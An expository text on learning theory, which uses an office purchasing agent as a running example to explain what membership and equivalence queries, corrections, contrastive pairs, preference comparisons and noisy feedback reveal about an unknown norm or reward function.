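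Adding more types of question doesn't always help if the learner can only submit hypotheses from the class. Angluin reports a construction, devised by participants in a seminar at Santa Cruz, that shows this for six types of query. In office terms, there are two price lists with N items each. Norm number j permits only item j on list X, and everything except item j on list Y. Whenever the learner submits a wrong norm, the teacher can give an answer that eliminates only that norm, so the learner may need N − 1 queries even with all six types available. One query would be enough if the learner could submit the rule "nothing on list X, everything on list Y", which isn't in the class, because any counterexample to it identifies the correct norm.

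Fewer people can answer equivalence queries than membership queries. *Learning Balls of Strings from Edit Corrections* (Becerra-Bonache, de la Higuera and colleagues, 2008) remarks that a child can ask its mother whether a sentence is correct, but not whether the child knows English. Angluin also doubted that an expert could answer equivalence queries reliably, and suggested random tests as a substitute for the teacher's "yes." The problem with membership queries is that the learner must come up with a complete case. In Angluin's example, a system would have to draw a realistic X-ray of a tumor to ask about it.

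In practice, an equivalence query often consists of using the hypothesis until something goes wrong. Angluin describes a debugging system built by Ehud Shapiro that works this way. The programmer runs a program until they notice a wrong result, which serves as the counterexample. The system then traces how the program reached that result, asking the programmer whether particular intermediate results are right, until it finds the faulty line. An agent could similarly respond to a complaint about an order by asking a few specific questions to find out which part of its rule was wrong.

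### Learning a procedure with L*

Angluin's best-known algorithm, L*, uses both membership and equivalence queries to learn any norm that a *finite automaton* can express. A finite automaton is a device with finitely many states that reads a sequence of steps one at a time. Each step either changes its state or leaves it the same, and its final state determines whether the whole sequence is permitted. An automaton can check that a sign-off came before an order, but it can't check that refunds didn't outnumber purchases, because that would require counting without a limit.

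Neither type of query is enough on its own in practice. Lecture notes from the University of Warsaw point out that infinitely many automaton norms agree with any finite set of answers to membership queries. Equivalence queries alone work in principle, because the learner can try all automata one by one, but this could take far too long.

The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present a compact version of L*. The learner keeps a list of beginnings and a list of endings, and asks whether each beginning followed by each ending is permitted. If two beginnings get different verdicts with the same ending, they must lead to different states. The learner then extends each beginning by one step, and adds the longer sequence to the list if its pattern of verdicts matches none of the beginnings already there. When there are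 no new patterns, the learner builds an automaton with one state for each beginning and submits it.

As an invented example, suppose the acts are complete records of sign-offs and orders, and the norm is that every order needs a sign-off since the previous order. The learner starts with the empty record, which is permitted. A lone sign-off is also permitted, but a lone order is forbidden, so the learner adds "order" to its list of beginnings. No further step produces a new pattern, so the learner submits its first hypothesis, that any record containing an order is forbidden.

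The manager replies that "sign-off, order" is permitted. The hypothesis treats a record with one sign-off as equivalent to the empty record, but adding an order to each gives different verdicts. So the learner adds "sign-off" to its table as a new beginning and "order" as a new ending. The table is now as follows.

| Beginning | Verdict if nothing follows | Verdict if an order follows |
|---|---|---|
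| Empty record | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Sign-off | Permitted | Permitted |
| Order | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Every longer record the learner tries matches one of these rows. For instance, "sign-off, order" matches the empty record because the order has used up the sign-off. The resulting automaton has three states, and the manager answers "yes." The learner needed two equivalence queries and ten membership queries.

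With a longer counterexample, the learner must find the step where its hypothesis goes wrong. It replaces an initial part of the counterexample with the beginning that its hypothesis treats as equivalent, and asks whether the verdict stays the same. It repeats this with longer or shorter parts, halving the range of possible steps each time, until it finds the step where the verdict changes.

The beginnings on the list always lead to different states of the smallest correct automaton. If that automaton has m states, the list can't have more than m entries, and since each counterexample adds at least one, there are at most m equivalence queries. If there are s kinds of step and the longest counterexample has n steps, the number of membership queries is at most

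m log2 n + m²(1 + s).

For a norm with 50 states, ten kinds of step and counterexamples of up to 1,000 steps, this comes to about 28,000 questions. That is far fewer than the number of possible automata, but far more than an office manager would be willing to answer. When the target is software or hardware, a computer can answer the questions, and Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that L* has many uses in designing and verifying systems.

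### When people correct only overstepping

An equivalence query reveals both kinds of error, but everyday correction often reveals only one. The manager notices an order the agent shouldn't have placed, but probably doesn't notice one it could have placed and didn't. Suppose the cap is $300 and the agent believes it is $100. The agent never orders anything above $100, so the manager never has a reason to object and the agent never discovers its mistake. If the agent instead believes the cap is $500, it will discover its mistake, but only by placing an order the norm forbids.

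Learning theorists call this situation *apple tasting*, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite into it. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) study a learner that sees the right answer only when it predicts "1," which here means going ahead with the act. They prove that, depending on the class, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds stays below a constant, grows like the square root of T, or grows in proportion to T. Growth like the square root of T doesn't occur with full feedback.

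An invented case shows where the square root comes from. An agent knows that exactly one of an unlimited number of suppliers is authorized. It receives 10,000 requests, each naming a supplier, and gets a verdict only if it places the order. With full feedback, it could decline every request until its first mistake, which would reveal the authorized supplier. If it declines everything under one-sided feedback, it never finds out which supplier is authorized and could be wrong 10,000 times.

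A better method is to place an order with an untested supplier one time in 100, at random. The agent then places at most about 100 forbidden orders on average, and declines about 100 requests for the authorized supplier before first trying it. No method can do much better, because the adversary can name 100 suppliers in turn, 100 times each. If the agent is likely to try each one, it places dozens of forbidden orders. If it probably won't try one of them, that one may be the authorized supplier, and the agent probably misses 100 good orders.

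A learner can still learn from one-sided feedback if it experiments. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) shows that such a learner can keep the number of mistakes growing more slowly than the number of rounds for exactly the same classes as with full feedback, even if it can't act at random. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) applies the same standard to a learner that also picks which case to judge next. This is closer to the position of an agent that decides what to try.

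But these results count a forbidden order and a missed opportunity as one mistake each. That is reasonable when the stakes are low, as with apples and perhaps office supplies. If some forbidden acts are disastrous, an agent that deliberately tries a few of them to learn isn't acceptable, however slowly its mistakes accumulate.

One solution is for the manager to check the agent's rule before the agent acts on it, and to let examples of permitted conduct correct the agent's excessive caution. *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007) surveys what a learner can do with this combination. The learner receives a stream of permitted acts. Whenever its current hypothesis permits something the norm forbids, it also receives one such forbidden act, called a *negative counterexample*.

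They report that this is enough to identify every *indexed family*, meaning every class of norms that can be listed so that an algorithm can decide whether any given norm on the list permits any given act. The learner uses a slightly modified form of identification by enumeration, guessing the first norm on its list that no example or counterexample has ruled out. If a norm listed before the true one forbids an act that the true norm permits, that act eventually appears among the examples. If it permits an act that the true norm forbids, the teacher supplies a counterexample as soon as the learner guesses that norm. So for these classes, the learner doesn't need a label for every forbidden act.

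Negative counterexamples can also make learning much faster. If exactly one act is forbidden, a learner can identify the norm from examples alone, but there is no advance limit on how many times it will change its mind. With negative counterexamples, it guesses that nothing is forbidden and then changes its mind once. For some classes, ten mind changes are enough with negative counterexamples, while a learner on a full labelled stream may need 2,046. A counterexample always bears on the learner's current mistake, unlike many labels that arrive at random.

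The choice of counterexample affects how quickly the agent learns. Suppose the norm is either some spending cap or no cap at all, and the agent guesses that there is no cap. If the manager responds with the smallest forbidden order, the agent learns the cap immediately. If the manager can respond with any forbidden order, such as one for a billion dollars, the agent still eventually learns the cap but may have to revise its guess many more times.

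A more serious problem arises if the manager can think only of counterexamples no larger than the orders that have already come up. Suppose the true cap is $300 and the agent guesses that there is no cap. The approved orders are all $300 or less, and every forbidden order is larger, so the manager never finds a counterexample. The agent then has to learn from examples alone, which doesn't work for this class. Jain and Kinber list the general result that some indexed families become unlearnable under this limit. The limit seems to apply to many human teachers, who correct a rule by thinking of cases like the ones they have seen.

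If the manager says only that the rule permits too much, without giving an example, the agent can still identify exactly the same classes in the limit as it could with counterexamples, though it may take longer. *Iterative Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, by Jain and Kinber, studies a learner that has limited long-term memory and tests each new hypothesis with the teacher. Such learners can work without ever abandoning the first correct hypothesis they reach. Outside the indexed families, however, an algorithm can identify some classes from a labelled stream but not from examples and negative counterexamples.

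Refusals that don't respond to the learner's hypothesis are less useful. Jain and Kinber describe a theorem by Takeshi Shinohara about a learner that sees every permitted act and at least some fixed number of arbitrary forbidden ones. If every norm in a class forbids at least that many acts, the refusals don't make the class identifiable unless it was already identifiable without them. For example, if a rule has at least five exceptions and the manager mentions five, the agent still can't tell whether there is a sixth.

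If the teacher may choose the refusals to suit the norm, two refusals are enough to identify any norm whose permitted acts a program can list. This works because the teacher and learner can use the refused acts as a code, so that refusing act 4,017 means "the norm is number 4,017." The code mostly stops working when the teacher may add other refusals that the learner can't tell apart from the chosen ones. How much the learner can infer from a correction therefore depends partly on what the learner knows about how the teacher picks it.

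### A better act in place of a bad one

People often correct others by showing them what to do. For example, an agent drafts a $1,000 order, and its manager changes it to $300. If the agent knows that the manager always makes the smallest possible change, it learns from this one correction that the cap on orders is $300. If the manager might have chosen any acceptable amount, the agent learns only that the cap is at least $300.

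*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) analyzes a learner that receives even less information. At each step the learner produces an act, and an adversary then shows it a new permitted act. The learner is never told whether its own act was permitted, so it may not know whether it made a mistake. Still, with N candidate norms it can limit itself to at most log2 N mistakes, which again means at most 19 for a million norms.

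The learner gives each norm a starting weight of 1. An act's score is the total weight of the norms that permit it, and the learner always produces the new act with the highest score. When it sees the permitted act, it sets the weight of every norm that forbids that act to zero. It doubles the weight of every norm that permits that act but forbids the one the learner produced.

The total weight never rises, so it stays at or below N. The learner chose the act with the most support, so the norms that permit that act had at least as much total weight as those that permit the act shown. The norms that permit only the learner's act therefore lose at least as much weight as the norms that permit only the act shown gain. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true norm, which never drops to zero, so after M mistakes its weight is 2^M. This can't exceed N, so M is at most log2 N.

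When the list of norms is infinite, a version of this method makes a number of mistakes that grows only with the logarithm of the true norm's position on the list. This guarantee covers only the learner's actions, so the learner may act correctly without ever settling on a single norm.

Becerra-Bonache and colleagues assume a more precise teacher. In a *correction query*, the learner proposes a sequence, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a permitted sequence with the smallest *edit distance* from it, meaning the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. They compare learning which sequences are permitted to finding a disk on a sheet of paper. If the learner proposes a point outside the disk, the teacher returns the nearest point in the disk, which lies on the straight line from the proposed point to the center. Two such corrections give two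 lines that cross at the center, and the radius is the distance from the center to either returned point.

The norms they study permit every sequence within some number of edits of a template. For example, the template could be "sign-off, sign-off," with up to two edits allowed. The agent doesn't know the template or the number of edits. It first proposes eight quotes in a row. The correction is the nearest permitted sequence, which always contains exactly two quotes: none from the template plus two from the edits. The agent then proposes eight sign-offs, and the correction contains four: two from the template plus two from the edits. The two counts add up to six, which is the template's length plus twice the number of edits.

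Finally, the agent proposes a long sequence that alternates quotes and sign-offs. The correction has four steps, which is the template's length plus the number of edits. Subtracting four from six shows that the norm allows two edits, so the template has no quotes and two sign-offs. In this example, three corrections identify the norm, plus a few shorter proposals to find out how long the test sequences should be. If the template contains several kinds of step, the agent needs more questions to find their order, but the total grows only in proportion to the length of the template, the number of edits and the number of kinds of step.

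Membership and equivalence queries together can't do this efficiently. If the template may have up to 20 steps of two kinds and the norm may allow no edits at all, the teacher can reject over a million proposals, with each rejection ruling out only one of the strictest norms. Becerra-Bonache and colleagues note that a learner that starts with one permitted sequence needs far fewer membership queries. Much of a correction's value here seems to come from the permitted act it contains.

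The method also tolerates some imprecision in the teacher's corrections. In simulations where the correction was the nearest permitted sequence 90% of the time and a more distant one otherwise, the algorithm still found about 75% of the norms exactly.

Corrections of this kind are useful when most proposals are wrong and the permitted acts lie close together. They don't help when almost everything is permitted, which Becerra-Bonache and colleagues prove for automata that reject exactly one sequence. If that sequence has 20 steps, each of two possible kinds, the agent may propose all 1,048,575 permitted sequences of that length and hear "yes" every time, because the manager has nothing to correct until the agent proposes the forbidden one.

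## What can comparisons reveal?

People often find it easier to compare two acts than to judge one on its own, and developers of AI chatbots rely on this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a numerical score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

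Comparisons can carry different information. Suppose the ordering agent asks about a $60 lamp and a $900 chair. If the manager answers that exactly one is permitted but doesn't say which, the answer is a *contrastive pair*. If the manager adds that the lamp is the permitted one, the answer is a *marked pair*. The manager might instead say only that the lamp is the better order, in which case both orders may be permitted, both may be forbidden, or only the lamp may be permitted.

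### One permitted, one forbidden

Li and colleagues point out that people collect contrastive pairs when individual labels are sensitive or expensive. For example, an auditor might report that one of two orders broke the rules without revealing which employee was at fault.

In their model, every permitted act must eventually appear in some pair, while some forbidden acts may never appear. Each norm has to permit at least one act and forbid at least one, since otherwise there are no pairs to show. They prove that a countable class of such norms is identifiable from contrastive pairs if and only if it meets two conditions:

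- Every norm in the class has a tell-tale set, as in Angluin's theorem for examples alone.
- If neither of two norms is narrower than the other, they have at least one permitted act in common, and every act is permitted by at least one of them.

To see where the second condition comes from, take two norms. A pair fits both if it contains an act that both permit and an act that neither permits, or an act that only the first permits and an act that only the second permits. If neither norm is narrower than the other, the adversary can always form pairs of the second kind. It fails only if the norms share a permitted act and there is no act that both forbid to pair it with. Otherwise it can show every permitted act of both norms in pairs that fit both, and the learner sees the same stream whichever norm is right.

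Suppose the firm has two suppliers, and the norm permits either all orders from Smith and none from Jones, or the reverse. One example of a permitted order would show which norm is intended. But suppose the agent learns only that exactly one of "toner from Smith" and "toner from Jones" is permitted, then learns the same about paper, and so on. Every such pair contains one order from each supplier and fits both norms, so no stream of pairs can distinguish them. Li and colleagues give the same example in abstract form, with two infinite norms that have no permitted act in common. Adding a third supplier that both norms forbid wouldn't guarantee that the agent could identify the norm, because the adversary never has to include that supplier in a pair.

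Some ordinary rules run into the same problem. Suppose the norm is either "only orders under $100" or "only orders on weekdays." The adversary can pair a cheap Tuesday order with an expensive Saturday one, and an expensive Tuesday order with a cheap Saturday one. Each pair contains exactly one permitted order under either rule, so all the pairs fit both rules. The agent could easily distinguish the rules if it saw examples of permitted orders instead.

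Spending caps don't have this problem. The cheaper order in a pair is always the permitted one, so the agent can tell which is permitted without the manager saying so. For example, a pair of orders for $200 and $500 shows that the cap is at least $200 and below $500.

For the class "exactly one act is forbidden," contrastive pairs are much more useful than examples. Each pair contains one permitted act and one forbidden act, so the forbidden act appears in every pair. If the first pair is acts 3 and 7, the agent knows that one of them is forbidden and everything else is permitted. If the next different pair is acts 3 and 5, the forbidden act must be 3, the only act in both pairs. The adversary can delay this by repeating the first pair, but it must eventually show act 5, which it can pair only with act 3. The agent can therefore wait for two different pairs and then identify the forbidden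 act with certainty. With examples alone, infinitely many candidates remain at every step. This result assumes that every pair is accurate, though Li and colleagues also analyze streams in which some pairs are wrong.

These classes leave out the norm that permits everything. No contrastive pair fits that norm, so no stream belongs to it, and adding it to a class can't make a learner fail. The class "at most one act is forbidden" includes that norm, and would count as identifiable from pairs if the norm were allowed, although it isn't identifiable from examples. But this would mean very little, because a manager who objects to nothing could never give the agent a pair.

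How far a set of pairs narrows down the possible labelings also depends on which acts the pairs share. If exactly one of the lamp and the chair is permitted, and exactly one of the chair and a desk, then the lamp and the desk have the same status. Li and colleagues show that when pairs connect a group of acts, only two labelings of the group remain, each the opposite of the other. If ten pairs link eleven acts in a chain, for example, a label for any one of the acts settles the rest. If the ten pairs have no acts in common, 2^10 = 1,024 labelings remain. Unless the norm class rules some of them out, the agent needs ten more labels.

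Marking the permitted act in each pair removes this ambiguity, so the agent can tell Smith's norm from Jones's after one pair. But if a class is unlearnable from examples and each of its norms forbids at least one act, marked pairs don't make it learnable. The adversary can pair every permitted act with the same forbidden act. Any narrower norm forbids that act too, so knowing it is forbidden doesn't help the agent tell a norm from narrower ones. For example, the agent still can't learn a general rule with at least one exception and no known limit on the number of exceptions. Marked pairs would be equivalent to a labelled stream only if every forbidden act also had to appear.

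### A ranking without a line

Judgements about which act is better can cover every pair of acts, including two permitted acts or two forbidden ones. But they leave out something that a single marked pair provides. Suppose the manager ranks four ways of getting toner, from best to worst:

1. refilling the old cartridge for $20
2. a generic cartridge for $50
3. a brand-name cartridge for $90
4. a brand-name cartridge by courier for $140

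Suppose also that whenever an option is permitted, every better option is too. Five norms fit this ranking. The manager may permit none of the options, only the refill, the best two, the best three, or all four. Under each of these norms, the manager would give the same answers to all six possible comparisons.

The same argument works for any number of acts. Let N and M be two norms that have the same ranking but different cutoffs between permitted and forbidden acts. Every stream of comparisons for N is also a stream for M, so the learner makes the same guesses in both cases. If it settles on N, it fails on M. This is true even if the answers contain no errors and every comparison comes up infinitely often.

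Comparisons can still eliminate most of the possible norms. With ten acts there are 1,024 norms, and a complete ranking leaves only eleven, one for each place where the line between permitted and forbidden acts could be. But this assumes that any act ranked above a permitted one is also permitted. If the printer is needed today, the manager may judge the courier order better and still forbid it because it exceeds the budget. The agent would have to know whether "better" means "more acceptable" or "more useful."

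Once comparisons have ranked the acts, a few direct verdicts are enough to find the line between permitted and forbidden ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, show that a learner that can ask for comparisons only has to find this threshold. It can ask whether the act in the middle of the ranking is permitted, then ask about the middle of the half that contains the line, and so on. For a ranking of a million acts, 20 such questions are enough. *Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls* (2019) describes an algorithm for when single comparisons are unreliable. The algorithm compares each option repeatedly with randomly chosen others, ranks the options by how often they win, and uses direct tests to search the ranking for the boundary between good and bad options.

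If the ranking has no end, as when a spending cap could be any size, the agent can ask about $100, $200, $400 and so on until the manager refuses, and then search between the last two amounts. But if there is no cap, the manager will never refuse.

Another way to locate the line is to include an option whose position people already know. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), people can reject all the responses, and a response counts as acceptable if it scores higher than rejecting them all. The manager could similarly compare each order with ordering nothing. But this puts the line in the right place only if the manager would rather have nothing than a forbidden order. If the manager forbids an over-budget order but would privately prefer it to a week without a printer, the agent will learn the wrong line.

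### From choices to numbers

A reward model gives scores, which may seem to contain more than a ranking. To get scores from choices, developers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which people choose partly at random and are more likely to choose the response with the higher reward. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that someone chooses A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

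With rewards of 2 and 0, the probability is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. With rewards of 102 and 100, both the numerator and the denominator are e^100 times larger, so the probability is unchanged. Choices can therefore identify only differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues explain. Developers have to fix the overall level by convention or use the scores only to compare responses.

A score of zero therefore has no particular meaning, and a positive score doesn't indicate that a response is permitted. The problem is worse when people only compare responses to the same request, because adding 100 to the scores of all responses to one request then doesn't change any predicted choice. If a user asks for something dangerous and both responses being compared should be forbidden, the better one may still score higher than a harmless answer to a different question.

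More generally, comparisons have to connect the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a fixed, finite set of items: the comparisons must be *strongly connected*, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, all the poems' scores can be raised or lowered together without changing the fit, so the scores don't show whether a poem is better than a recipe. Even within a group, if one poem wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so there is no best estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the data identify reward differences only within the range of cases the comparisons cover.

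The scale of the rewards is also uncertain if nobody knows how random people's choices are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for a model in which each response has an average reward and a standard deviation, because multiplying all of these by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper proposes also asking people whether each response meets two fixed standards. Suppose the standards are at 0 and 1 on the reward scale, and people judge a response to be above the lower one 84% of the time and above the higher one 50% of the time. If the rewards are normally distributed, the response must have an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.

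Even the inferred differences in reward depend on what we assume about why people's choices vary. If people choose A over B 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward difference of 2. But the same figure could come from people who always prefer A when they pay attention and pick at random 24% of the time, since 76% plus half of 24% is 88%. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies what comparisons reveal when people answer with limited attention and so may not give the judgement they would reach after considering everything relevant. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ranking if we can learn about it only through comparisons.

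### When the ambiguity is harmless

An agent may not need to know the exact rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to check whether a source of data is good enough for a particular use. It treats the source as a function f, where f(R) is all the data the source would produce if R were the true reward function. If f(R1) = f(R2), no amount of data from this source can distinguish R1 from R2. The *invariance partition* of f groups all reward functions that give the same data.

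A use of the learned reward function has an invariance partition too. Let g(R) be the result of using R, such as the course of action that R makes best. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for this use if

f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2).

In the toner example, all five norms produce the same ranking. This is harmless if the agent only has to pick the best option, because the refill comes first under every norm, but not if the agent has to list the permitted options.

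Skalse and colleagues apply this test to agents that act over many steps. Each step has a reward that may depend on the step's outcome, and later rewards are discounted, so they count for less. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of events, and people compare trajectories by their total discounted reward. The table gives the results for different kinds of comparison. The noisy choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

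| What people compare | What stays open with unlimited data | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of events of any length, with noisy choices | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Complete trajectories, with noisy choices | Shifts of reward between steps, and rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Stretches of any length, without errors | At least the scale and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, everything about the possible steps except the order of their rewards and which are zero | Not always |
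| Complete trajectories, without errors | At least the scale, shifts between steps, and rewards of unreachable steps | Not always |
| Gambles over complete trajectories, without errors | The scale, shifts between steps, and rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |

The shifts between steps are harmless because they cancel out. Suppose a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay. Adding 9 to the reward for getting a quote and subtracting 10 from whatever the agent does next leaves the total unchanged, because a loss of 10 one step later counts as a loss of 9 now. Comparing short stretches rules out such shifts, since people can judge the quote by itself. They can also compare it with an empty stretch, which has a reward of zero by definition, and this fixes the overall level, much as the option of rejecting everything does.

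Noisy choices reveal more than error-free ones. Suppose the outcomes are no toner, generic toner and brand-name toner, and their rewards are either 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. People who never make mistakes would rank them the same way in both cases. People who make noisy choices would choose generic toner over none about 73% of the time if its reward is 1, and about 99.99% if its reward is 9. The frequency of mistakes shows how close the rewards are. As Skalse and colleagues stress, this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times, so it isn't a reason to prefer careless judges.

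The difference matters when the agent faces risk. Suppose one supplier always delivers generic toner, while another delivers the brand-name kind half the time and otherwise nothing. The average reward from the second supplier is 5, so it is the better choice if generic toner is worth 1 but not if it is worth 9. Error-free rankings of the three outcomes can't show which supplier is better, but asking the manager to choose between the two would. This is why comparisons between gambles are enough to find the best policy.

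Even so, a reward function that is good enough in one environment may not work in another. If the comparisons don't determine the reward of a step that is impossible in the first environment, and that step is possible in the second, the agent has no reliable information about the step's reward. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for data that reveal only the average reward of each act, as demonstrations do. If the probabilities of an act's outcomes differ in the new environment, the learned reward function could assign the act any average reward there.

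An agent can find the best policy and still violate a norm. If at least one available act is permitted, and every act ranked at least as high as a permitted act is also permitted, an agent that always picks the best act does nothing forbidden, even if it never learns where the line between permitted and forbidden acts is. But if every available act is forbidden, the agent needs to know where that line is to realize that it should refuse.

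Sometimes the manager can't say which of two orders is better, because one is cheaper and the other will last longer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people answer that two options are equally good or that they are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better in every respect. Its version of the Bradley-Terry model gives each option a separate value for each objective, such as price or durability. Enough varied comparisons identify the sum of these values, so an agent can still find the policy with the best total.

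The individual values are harder to recover. With two objectives, the answers don't determine which is which or how far apart their values are. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of values fit the answers equally well. This would be a serious problem if the norm set a separate minimum for each objective, such as a minimum level of safety that no saving can make up for.

### Recovering a preference from finitely many choices

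A further problem with finitely many comparisons is that a choice doesn't show whether the person cared. If a subject called Bob picks coffee over tea, he may prefer coffee, or he may have picked at random because the experimenter, Alice, told him to choose. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, count a preference as fitting Bob's choices if each option he chose is at least as good as the one he passed up. Total indifference, where every option is as good as every other, then fits every possible set of choices, so Alice has to exclude it in advance.

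They do this by requiring *local strictness*. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′ as close as we like to x and y such that x′ is strictly better than y′. Bob may still be indifferent between two options, but a slight change to them can always break the tie. For example, if he is indifferent between two orders, making one a cent cheaper might be enough. A preference that is indifferent between all options violates this condition at every pair.

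Suppose two different locally strict preferences, A and B, both fit all of Bob's choices so far. Because they differ, one of them, say A, ranks some option x strictly above another option y, while B ranks y at least as high as x. Local strictness means that very close to x and y there are options x′ and y′ such that B ranks y′ strictly above x′. If they are close enough, A still ranks x′ strictly above y′, because the preferences are assumed to be continuous. Both strict rankings also hold for all options close enough to x′ and y′. If Alice's tests eventually include options close to every possible option and compare all of them with each other, Bob must at some point choose between two options that A and B rank in opposite ways, and his choice will rule out one of the two preferences.

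However, this doesn't guarantee that Alice's estimates get close to Bob's preference, because the class could include a different wrong preference for every finite experiment. In an example from the paper, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, which we can read as the share of recycled paper in an order, and Bob prefers larger numbers. Alice tests many shares but never exactly 0. After any finite number of tests, Bob's choices still fit a preference that ranks 0 as high as 1, with quality falling steeply from 0 to some tiny untested share and then rising again. Further tests can rule out some of these preferences, but another with an even smaller worst share always remains. As the worst share shrinks toward 0, these preferences approach one on which 0 is at least as good as everything else.

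*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, proves that if continuity is the only restriction, then for options such as bundles of goods in limited quantities, Alice's estimates can fit Bob's choices perfectly at every stage and still converge to total indifference, whatever he actually prefers. No finite part of the record gives a reliable approximation of his preference, even though the complete infinite record would reveal it exactly.

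To prevent this, the class has to be *closed*, meaning that it contains any preference that its members approach. The limit in the recycled paper example isn't locally strict, so no closed class of locally strict preferences can contain that whole sequence. Chambers and colleagues prove that with a closed class of this kind and sufficiently varied tests, any preferences in the class that fit the growing record converge to a single one. If Bob's preference is in the class, they converge to his. One way to get such a class is to assume that people prefer more of a good to less and to limit how much each extra unit can matter.

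They also allow for mistakes. If Bob is more likely to choose the option he prefers than the other one, and randomly drawn options are almost never tied, Alice can pick the preference that contradicts the fewest of his choices. As the number of choices grows, her estimate becomes almost certain to be close to his preference. She doesn't need to know how often he makes mistakes or which comparisons he finds hard. These assumptions are much weaker than the Bradley-Terry formula, but they let Alice recover only which options Bob prefers, not by how much.

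All of these results are about getting closer to the right preference, whereas identification in the limit requires the learner to reach exactly the right hypothesis and stay there. Suppose the agent is trying to learn the most the manager would pay to get an order one day sooner, which is somewhere between $0 and $10. It can ask whether faster delivery is worth an extra $5, then $2.50 or $7.50, and so on, halving the range each time. After ten answers the range is just under one cent wide, but it still contains infinitely many amounts. The agent's estimates converge to the right amount but may never equal it, so at any stage the agent could still be wrong about an offer priced very close to that amount.

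If the agent knows the amount is a whole number of cents, there are only 1,001 possibilities. It can ask about prices that fall halfway between two cents, so the manager is never indifferent. Ten accurate answers are enough to identify the amount exactly.

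## What if the feedback is mistaken or people disagree?

Almost every result so far assumes that the feedback is correct. But a manager who approves hundreds of orders will eventually approve one by mistake, and for some classes of norms a single mistake makes identification impossible.

One such class contains the norms that forbid exactly one act. A learner can identify the right norm from correct examples of permitted acts. But if one example may be false, an adversary can present every act as permitted. Whether the norm forbids act 4 or act 9, this stream contains one false example, the forbidden act. As Li and colleagues point out, the learner sees the same stream whichever norm is right, so no method can identify the norm.

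With contrastive pairs, a learner can identify this class despite any finite number of false pairs. Every correct pair includes the forbidden act, so for each act it has seen, the learner counts the pairs that leave that act out. It then guesses the act with the lowest count. In an example adapted from Li and colleagues, act 4 is forbidden and the pairs are {4, 1}, {4, 2}, {1, 5}, {4, 3}, {4, 5} and {4, 6}. The third pair is false because both acts are permitted.

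| Act | Pairs that include it | Pairs that leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |

The count for act 4 can never exceed the number of false pairs. Every other count keeps growing, because the stream must show all the permitted acts and each correct pair can include only one of them. The learner therefore settles on act 4 without knowing how many pairs are false. But it can no longer be certain, as it could after two different pairs when all pairs were correct, because without a known limit on the number of false pairs, any finite record is consistent with any act being forbidden.

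### How many errors a class can survive

Suppose the learner knows that at most k pairs are false. Li and colleagues prove that the two conditions for identifying a class from error-free pairs then become stricter:

- Every norm still needs a tell-tale set, but any strictly narrower norm in the class must now forbid at least 2k + 1 of its acts instead of one.
- If neither of two norms is narrower than the other, they must have at least 2k + 1 permitted acts in common instead of one, and they still can't both forbid the same act.

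An example with spending caps of $100 and $200, and orders in whole hundreds, shows where 2k + 1 comes from. The caps differ only on the $200 order. The adversary pairs $200 with $300 once, and then pairs $100 with $300 forever. Every pair is correct if the cap is $200, and only the first is false if the cap is $100, so an agent that has to allow for one false pair can't tell which cap is right.

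If $150 orders are also possible, the caps differ on two orders, but an allowance of one false pair is still enough. The adversary pairs $200 with $300, which is false under the lower cap, and $150 with $100, which is false under the higher one. Each disputed order requires one false pair, but the adversary can choose which norm makes that pair false. An allowance of k errors therefore covers 2k disputed acts.

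If orders can be for any whole number of dollars and the caps are multiples of $100, neighboring caps give different results for 100 order amounts. The agent can then identify the cap with up to 49 false pairs, but not with 50. Errors make it much harder to distinguish norms that differ only in a rare exception, because a single error can hide the exception.

If the number of false pairs is finite but the agent doesn't know an upper limit on it, no norm in the class may be narrower than another, which is a much stricter requirement. This rules out spending caps altogether, since the agent can never exclude the possibility that 50 pairs were false.

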